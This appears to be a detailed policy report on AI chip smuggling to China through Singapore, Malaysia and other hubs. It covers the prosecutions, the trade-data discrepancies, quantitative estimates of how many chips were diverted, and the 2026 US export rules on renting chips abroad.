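Aperia's chief executive pleaded not guilty in July 2026, and his lawyer called the charges wrong, according to *Singapore Brings New Charges in the Nvidia Chip Fraud Case* (Syzov, 2026). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus of wrongdoing, and the server makers are legally the victims in the case.

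None of the published charges is for breaking export controls. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told parliament that Singapore enforces only its own laws (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026). To secure fraud convictions, prosecutors must prove that the defendants lied to the suppliers, but not that the servers reached China. This makes convictions easier to obtain, but they may leave the servers' final destination unproven.

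### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker: co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired from around October 2023 to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China without licences, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment covers servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 chips.

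The $2.5 billion covers all the servers that went to the intermediary, though much of the press coverage treats the whole sum as smuggled goods. Epoch AI found that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that "most" of the intermediary's orders went to China through a network of brokers, so Epoch AI assumes in its model that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were diverted.

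Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. The plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it does not establish the full sum or the guilt of the other two. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Super Micro points out that it is not a defendant and says the case has not affected its operations. It has ended Sun's contract and cut ties with the other two. Choudhury (2026) reports in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* that Nvidia responded to the indictment by calling strict compliance a priority and saying it works closely with customers and the government.

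If the allegations are true, the manufacturer's checks failed because some of its own people were working against them. That leaves outside authorities as the main safeguard. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the intermediary, but Epoch AI notes that a long time passed before the indictment made the allegations public. Other sellers may not have known the buyer was under suspicion.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine defendants over an alleged scheme to export AI servers (Prior, 2026, *Super Micro Stock Price Slides As Taiwan Prosecutors Indict Nine*). US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company, who is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Some of the strongest evidence that chips reached China comes from a much smaller US case against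 a company called Hao Global. Based on a plea deal, Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100-equivalents in that case as having probably reached China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Its new Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and The New York Times, puts Megaspeed's total imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025, the most of any company in Southeast Asia. C4ADS's own research found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

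The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips to China rests largely on a gap between its imports and the equipment Nvidia counted at its sites. According to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs up to November 2025, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that US officials noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data-centre capacity. The other 50,000 GPUs, worth about $1.7 billion, may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia had not counted. Epoch AI gives less weight to the allegation than to the Super Micro indictment, and its estimate allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none of them.

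Two countries have investigated Megaspeed. The US Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. On 24 June, US agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

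Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. A year later, police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences connected with them, but concluded that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information about her role in the company. They warned her and barred her from returning. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom have been in Singapore since the investigation began.

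The US and Singapore shared little information. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the US interest in Megaspeed on the day of the end-use check, although the US investigation had begun the year before. Singapore wanted information from Super Micro, which it accuses of "limited cooperation". It asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, and reports that it has received little. Super Micro maintains that it cooperated, according to Prior's *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* (2026). These delays matter because neither government could trace the servers alone. Singapore had the buyers' declarations, but the sales records and evidence of the final destination were abroad. By late November 2026 the two countries were working on a mechanism to help enforce the US controls, according to The Star's *Singapore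 working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

BIS announced on 23 November 2026 that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them with anything covered by US export law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listings cover Megaspeed's Malaysian and Thai affiliates and an alias, which makes it harder for the business to continue under a related name.

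The BIS rule bases the listing only on a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will become involved in diversion. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) goes further, describing Megaspeed as a company that US authorities allege diverted chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said that it follows US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Megaspeed is not among the six companies charged in Singapore.

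Megaspeed was added to the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. When sales stopped, $4.6 billion of hardware had already been imported or was on its way. The listing restricts further supplies but does not recover missing servers or disable those Megaspeed still has.

### Trade and purchasing records

In a September 2026 study, C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. They averaged about $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one server in the order Liu describes.

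Earlier research found the same kind of route. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used export data to trace six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. In an investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan whose labels identified restricted chips.

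In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established Nvidia authorisation often sold them. One state research institute bought four A100s for a communications platform. The buyers probably included military researchers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* cites a Reuters report that the Harbin Institute of Technology, known for work on missiles and satellites, bought a Super Micro system with eight A100s in July 2025.

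C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low. The procurement records cover little more than six months, and C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents or trade data. The totals would miss a shipment labelled "computer parts" or a purchase by a private company that publishes no tenders. The gap is large. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China in two months, which is 38 times the value of all 50 shipments. The totals are evidence that the routes exist, but they give almost no indication of the scale of the trade.

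The university figures may overcount illegal imports, because a chip bought in 2025 did not necessarily enter China illegally. The A100 has needed a licence only since October 2022, so a reseller could have imported one lawfully before then. This does not apply to the newest chips, which have been controlled since they went on sale.

Chinese financing documents may show that restricted chips reached China through Malaysia. They list a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs, as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Another record lists a GB200 server at the same facility. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, says it shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence. If any of those racks are now in Shanghai, the licence did not prevent their diversion.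 The documents alone do not prove that the equipment is in Shanghai or show how it got there.

### Similarities to the Russian trade

Shell buyers and false declarations appear in both trades. A trader in Bishkek could order machine parts for a Russian factory, much as a company in Southeast Asia could order servers for a Chinese company. But the false statements tend to differ. In the Russian trade they often concerned the destination, which mirror statistics can reveal. In the Singapore case the servers did reach the region, and the alleged lie was about who would use them. Mirror statistics cannot detect this, because both customs offices may have recorded the first shipment correctly.

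China has no equivalent of the Eurasian customs union with Malaysia, Vietnam or India, so servers in those countries have to cross a customs border to reach it. Nor do servers bound for Malaysia have to pass through China. Officials in the intermediary country therefore have a chance to stop the chips, whereas Kazakh officials usually had no such chance with the goods they handled. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found suggest that officials often did not stop the chips, even when the trade records named them. Malaysia, for example, did not require a permit for such exports until July 2025.

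The chip trade also seems much more concentrated than the trade with Russia. One intermediary in the Super Micro case allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers, equal to half the $5 billion rise in Western exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan that Chupilkin and colleagues measured. Stopping a single buyer can therefore achieve far more than it did in the Russian trade, as long as the authorities identify that buyer before the servers leave.

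## How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has counted the restricted chips in China, so researchers estimate the total from the cases that have become public. Epoch AI, a research group, published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median for all smuggling through the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured here in 8-bit operations per second. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one.

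The median estimate of diverted chips is equal to about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. These shares imply that China had about 9% of the world total, close to the roughly 10% that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* derives from customs records since 2022. At the top of the estimate's range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

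### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI began with a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. These diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is larger because many of the chips were B200s, each of which counts as 2.5 H100s. In the Super Micro case, for example, Epoch AI assumes 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, which comes to about 140,000 H100-equivalents (40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000).

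Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the total. It may be too high, because courts have tested few of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. It may also be far too low, because it includes only schemes that somebody noticed. Epoch AI corrects for both problems. In simplified form, its calculation is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

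Epoch AI gives each factor in its estimate a range. It assumes that 50–100% of the Super Micro servers and 0–100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reached China. It puts the accuracy of the reports at 61–94%, with a median of 80%, and the share of smuggling detected at a median of about 25%.

Using middle values, the calculation starts with three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of Megaspeed's and all of the roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents in the smaller cases, which add up to about 191,000. Multiplying by 80% gives 153,000, and dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000. The table changes one value at a time.

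| Change | Total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| None | 610,000 |
| 10% of smuggling detected | 1,530,000 |
| 60% detected | 255,000 |
| 80% detected | 190,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 435,000 |
| All of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 790,000 |
| Half of the Super Micro servers reached China | 500,000 |
| All of the Super Micro servers reached China | 725,000 |

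Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain factor and records the results. For this part of the estimate, the median was 530,000 and the 90% range was 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces a range almost as wide. Epoch AI gives that rate as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a note, a difference that affects only the lower end of the results.

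The detection rate is also the assumption with the least evidence. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% are. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. But some investigations are still secret.

A detection rate of 25% means that for every smuggled chip in the known cases, three more went unnoticed. In the simplified calculation, the unnoticed chips amount to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, or 46 operations the size of Aperia's. A few more schemes on the scale of Super Micro's could also account for that number, but a scheme that large needs many accomplices and leaves a long trail of orders. If large schemes are easier to detect than small ones, 25% is probably too low for most of the known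 volume, which would make the resulting total too high.

### The count from inside China

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller. Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate from the Chinese end:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through such sellers

The counts of sellers come from journalists. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and interviewed 11. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

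Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024. It assumed that 57–96% of smuggled chips went through these sellers, with a median of 82%, and that the final users arranged the rest themselves. If 75 sellers had handled 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, they would have sold 120,000 chips. Dividing by the median share of 82% gives a total of about 146,000.

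Journalists published fewer seller counts in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for that year to 20–200 sellers. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled about $400 million of that.

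This second count gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wider because the count multiplies two poorly known numbers, the number of sellers and the amount each sold. If there were twice as many sellers as assumed and each sold three times as much, the total would be six times as large.

Epoch AI then averaged the two counts draw by draw, giving more weight to the count based on known diversions because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the higher count. Both distributions have a few very large values and no correspondingly small ones, so averaging raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, because the two counts rarely reach an extreme in the same draw.

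That narrowing is justified only if the two counts' errors are independent, and they are partly linked. Five cases appear in both databases, and although these are small, both counts also rely heavily on the same few newspapers. The uncertainty range is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Earlier estimates

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gives the best-known earlier estimate. It covers only 2024, with a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied 10% of the AI training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

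Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large quantities directly from server makers and send part of them to China. The allegations against Megaspeed, if true, would fit the second route.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is weak support for the estimate, because sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same servers twice, and CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

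Most of the difference between 140,000 and 660,000 comes from the period covered. About 70% of Epoch AI's total dates from 2025, when B200s became available and smugglers had more reason to bring in chips. The estimates for 2024 alone are much closer:

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | Not covered |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

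The remaining gap in computing power for 2024 comes mostly from different assumptions about the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that 83% were H100s or H200s and the rest mainly A100s, while CNAS puts the share of the newer chips at 67%. The two estimates agree on the number of chips, but this is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from Grunewald and Fist.

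ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also builds on the CNAS figure for 2024. It adds a new simulation for 2025, for a combined total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after a single indictment made the Super Micro allegations public.

ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents legally from foreign companies and made about 904,000 itself. On those figures, smuggled chips would provide a quarter of the computing power inside the country, compared with a third in Epoch AI's estimate. Both shares may overstate what smuggled chips contribute in practice, because Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers could repair one.

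### Malaysia's missing exports

Customs records provide evidence independent of indictments and of what smugglers tell reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI, September 2026).

If freight and insurance came to 5% of the import value, or $0.19 billion, the gap is

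(3.8 − 0.19) − 0.6 = $3.0 billion

With a 10% allowance, the gap is $2.8 billion. Freight and insurance would have to make up 84% of the import value to close it, which is far too high a share for goods as valuable as servers.

Here the exports are missing from Malaysian records, whereas in the Russian trade the imports were missing from Kyrgyz ones. This difference fits the traders' incentives. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them, while an exporter in Malaysia has to conceal the shipment from its supplier and from US investigators.

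Recorded imports normally run slightly above recorded exports, but here they are more than six times higher, so ordinary carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

China also buys ordinary servers, without restricted chips, for websites, storage and office software, and product codes don't reliably separate these from AI servers. Some of the $3.8 billion may therefore have nothing to do with export controls, so nobody can confidently convert the whole $3 billion gap into a number of smuggled chips. Ordinary servers don't explain the gap itself, though, because an honest exporter would normally declare them.

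**Country-of-origin rules.** Importing countries usually record goods as coming from the country where they were made, so legitimate indirect sales can also create a gap. If a Malaysian factory's ordinary servers reach China through a distributor in Singapore, their full value is included in the gap. If Malaysia's own figures showed server exports to Singapore, Hong Kong and other trading centres well below $3 billion, indirect sales could not account for the whole gap.

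The same rule hides some smuggling. A server built in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in Chinese statistics as Taiwanese if the importer declares its origin correctly. The only smuggled servers the gap can include are therefore those assembled in Malaysia or declared as Malaysian.

Goods can pass through a free commercial zone at a port or airport without formally entering the country. National trade figures may leave these goods out, so legal transit could also create a gap in the figures, but smugglers use these zones too. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers with AI chips, worth nearly 53 million ringgit (about $13 million), that had passed through the free zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport without permits, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). The shipper had declared them as "computer components" bound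 for another destination in Asia (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)).

Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case from October, in which the false label was "electric components". Such labels keep a shipment out of the export figures for servers. If the Chinese importer then declares the goods correctly, this creates the kind of gap that Juniewicz found. Both seizures came after the period her data cover, and together they are worth less than 1% of the gap.

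Malaysia received enough equipment to supply such a trade. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million in March 2023. Many of those systems went into a fast-growing data-centre industry, and some buyers were stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. But $3 billion of equipment could have been diverted over two years without leaving the country's data centres noticeably empty.

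Smuggling is probably the best explanation for a large part of the gap, since neither freight nor ordinary servers can account for it. Indirect sales and legal transit could still explain much of the gap, and a monthly breakdown would help to separate these explanations. A gap that opened suddenly as Nvidia's newest servers came onto the market would point to smuggling, while one that had existed for years would point to differences in record-keeping.

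At the Super Micro case's price of about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high, the same sum would buy about 85,000. Even at 170,000, most of the chips in the median estimate must have taken another route or entered under another description. These servers can't be added to the known cases because they may be the same machines.

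### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Epoch AI doesn't divide its count by region, but the locations of the known cases allow a rough breakdown.

| Cases | Location of the hub | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Singapore and Malaysia | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia and the fourth Singapore defendant | Singapore | 15,600 | 6% |
| ALX Solutions and the order Liu describes | Singapore and Malaysia | 4,000 | 1% |
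| Super Micro | Epoch AI names no country | 141,000 | 50% |
| Others | Not clearly tied to a hub | 10,000 | 4% |
| Gulf cases | None | 0 | 0% |

The evidence therefore ties at least 46% of the alleged total to Southeast Asia. The share would be 96% if the intermediary in the Super Micro case, which Epoch AI calls only "Company-1", was also there. But most of the 46% comes from Megaspeed, the weakest of the large allegations. Without Megaspeed's missing chips, the minimum share tied to the region falls to 11% of a smaller total. The shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, Malaysia and India are too small to change these figures.

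No case in the count involves a Gulf country. Fewer chips may have been available to divert there, because US licence requirements for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began in 2023, three years before those for Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators may also have looked less closely at the Gulf and missed cases there.

The correction for undetected cases adds hundreds of thousands of chips but doesn't assign them to any location. If undetected smuggling followed the same routes as the alleged cases, at least 46% of it went through Southeast Asia, or nearly all of it if the Super Micro intermediary was also there. The region's share would be smaller if smugglers avoid places where police have already made arrests.

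The count also excludes restricted chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought for data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A single unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026). These chips may never have entered China, so they don't count as smuggled under Epoch AI's definition, even where the seller lacked a required licence.

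Host governments can't fill these gaps from their own records. In December 2026 Malaysia asked the United States for the names of the firms that import advanced Nvidia chips. The minister responsible, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

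## Renting chips abroad and the US licence rules for host countries

Smuggling estimates leave out restricted chips that stay abroad and are rented to Chinese customers. US law mostly allowed such rentals until November 2026. BIS has tried to control them twice, first with a worldwide scheme that it never enforced, then with a narrower rule aimed at large Chinese tenants and five countries.

### Why renting was lawful

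BIS controls exports, and its definition of an export dates from a time when companies shipped their equipment or kept it on their own premises. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions in which BIS applied that definition to cloud computing:

- 2009: A company that supplies computing power does not become the exporter of whatever its customer makes with it. If an engineer designs a controlled part on rented servers and sends the design abroad, the engineer is the exporter.
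- 2011: For the same reason, a cloud company does not need export licences for foreign technicians who can see controlled data that customers keep on its machines.
- 2014: Letting customers use software over a network is not an export of the software, as long as they do not download it.

BIS based each opinion on particular facts and addressed the duties of cloud providers, not those of their customers. It never meant the opinions to be a complete set of rules. Still, the 2014 opinion allowed online software companies to grow without treating every log-in as a possible export.

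The opinions became important for AI after October 2022, when BIS cut off shipments of Nvidia's best chips to China. A Chinese laboratory could no longer receive an H100 but could still use one remotely in Johor, or even in the United States. Some remote use could still require a licence. In May 2025, for example, BIS warned that a supplier might need one if it knew that a Chinese tenant would train models for weapons or military intelligence.

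### How much capacity Chinese firms rent

Rentals leave no customs record, so figures on their scale are few and rough. The most specific is a forecast, cited by CSIS, that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, that much power could run roughly 450,000 of them. ByteDance would then have about two-thirds as much computing power in Malaysia as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

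This figure is a forecast. Some of the capacity may run ordinary servers, while newer chips would provide more computing per megawatt. A tenant "leasing capacity" may rent a building with power and cooling and install its own chips, or it may rent the chips as well. The South China Morning Post's unnamed source, who put the number of chips bought by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in the hundreds of thousands, was describing the first arrangement. The two figures may therefore cover some of the same machines, so adding them together could double-count.

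A Chinese-owned company needed a US licence to buy the chips, even in Malaysia, but generally did not need one to rent them from a Malaysian owner.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to set terms for host countries in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule divided countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Countries in the first were exempt from licensing, those in the second could expect licences to be approved, and those in the third, including China, could expect them to be refused. The rule aimed partly to limit China's use of data centres abroad.

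The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany. Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in the second tier, where licence applications were expected to be approved up to a cap. From 2025 to 2027, each second-tier country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a technology-security agreement with the United States could double its country's cap. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

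Approved operators could build beyond the country caps. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the rule split BIS's programme for trusted data centres in two. A "universal" validated end user, headquartered in a listed partner country, could build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A "national" validated end user received approval for a particular country.

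Under the scheme, BIS wanted countries and companies to receive large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. In terms of the earlier model of a host government's choice, this offer was both a reward for enforcement and a threat.

Many of those governments saw the rule mainly as a cap. A country that policed its data centres well but signed no agreement had the same cap as one that did not police them at all. The rule also divided the European Union, giving ten members free access and putting the rest, including Poland, in the second tier. Chip companies objected to losing sales, and CSIS expected resentful host countries to gradually use less American technology.

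Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but took another 18 months to publish one.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China dated from November 2023. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing section. When BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters did not know whether the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

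BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the licence rule had applied all along. But exporters had some reason to doubt this for a year, which could make it harder to prove that a seller knowingly broke the law.

The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators that already had such chips keep using and servicing them until further notice, provided they otherwise followed US export rules. At the same time, BIS pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig reads as a possible sign of closer enforcement.

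The same companies could still rent chips. A subsidiary that could not get a licence to buy them could sign a contract with a local data centre operator and use the operator's chips instead.

### The licence for data centres with Chinese tenants

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls rental by requiring a licence for the chips, without redefining rental as an export. Under the new section 744.24 of BIS's regulations, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

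The restriction can apply to a data centre in any foreign country, depending on where the tenant's company has its headquarters. A site in Johor or Frankfurt is covered if its customer is a large Chinese laboratory. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the restriction as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP. The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

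| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

At the price in the order Liu describes, 95 servers holding 760 H100s would cost about $38 million. With GB300s, a tenant would pass the threshold with its third 72-chip rack. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of processing power, tenants need fewer machines to reach it with each new generation of chips.

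A tenant just below the threshold could still do useful work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million hours of computing on H800s, which 760 chips could supply in five months. The largest models are a different matter. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled certain models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each of 760 H100s performed 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its maximum speed, together they would need about ten years to reach that number:

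10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (760 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 330 million seconds

The threshold is low enough to obstruct training a leading model at one site, but it still allows smaller models, experiments and a good deal of commercial service.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the limit works. An operator must add up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites that operate as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. If a company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in a linked building in Thailand, the combined total is 12.64 million, so the licence requirement applies.

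The control can also apply after the chips arrive, because BIS treats a change of use inside a country as a kind of transfer. If an operator buys 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks and later rents half of them to a Chinese laboratory, it needs a licence for the new use, even if it had no part in the original export. Without this provision, operators could avoid the control by waiting until after delivery to sign Chinese customers.

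Suppliers also cannot avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product. US export law often exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption no longer applies when the seller knows that a large Chinese tenant will use the covered chips inside a server.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter most to ByteDance, which runs TikTok's recommendations but also develops language models. Both use the same sort of chips, so an operator may know how many ByteDance has rented without knowing what they are being used for at a given time.

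Data centres that already served large Chinese customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". BIS also gave certain shipments already in transit 30 days of protection.

### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule applies to chips by destination, regardless of who rents them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

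BIS also restored the licence requirements that the Diffusion Rule had absorbed into its worldwide scheme. These cover Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS uses for countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns or are under arms embargoes. The October 2023 rules had used these groups to require licences for exports to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Exports to most other countries no longer need a licence based on destination alone.

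| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing licences | Nearly all outside the first tier | Three older country groups and five added countries |
| National cap | About 50,000 H100s for most second-tier countries | None announced |
| Easier treatment | Approved operators and small orders | Companies with a US headquarters or parent |
| Chinese tenants | One of several concerns | A separate licence above 12,000,000 TPP |
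| Reward for the host government | A doubled cap for signing an agreement | None announced |

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In return, BIS wants reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centre in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. However, the separate control on Chinese tenants still applies to the American company.

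This arrangement gives BIS regular information about the companies it can most easily punish. But whether an operator needs a licence depends on its ownership rather than its conduct, so a Singaporean operator with excellent customer records needs one that an American operator with poor records does not. A host government may suspect that the rule serves US business as much as US security.

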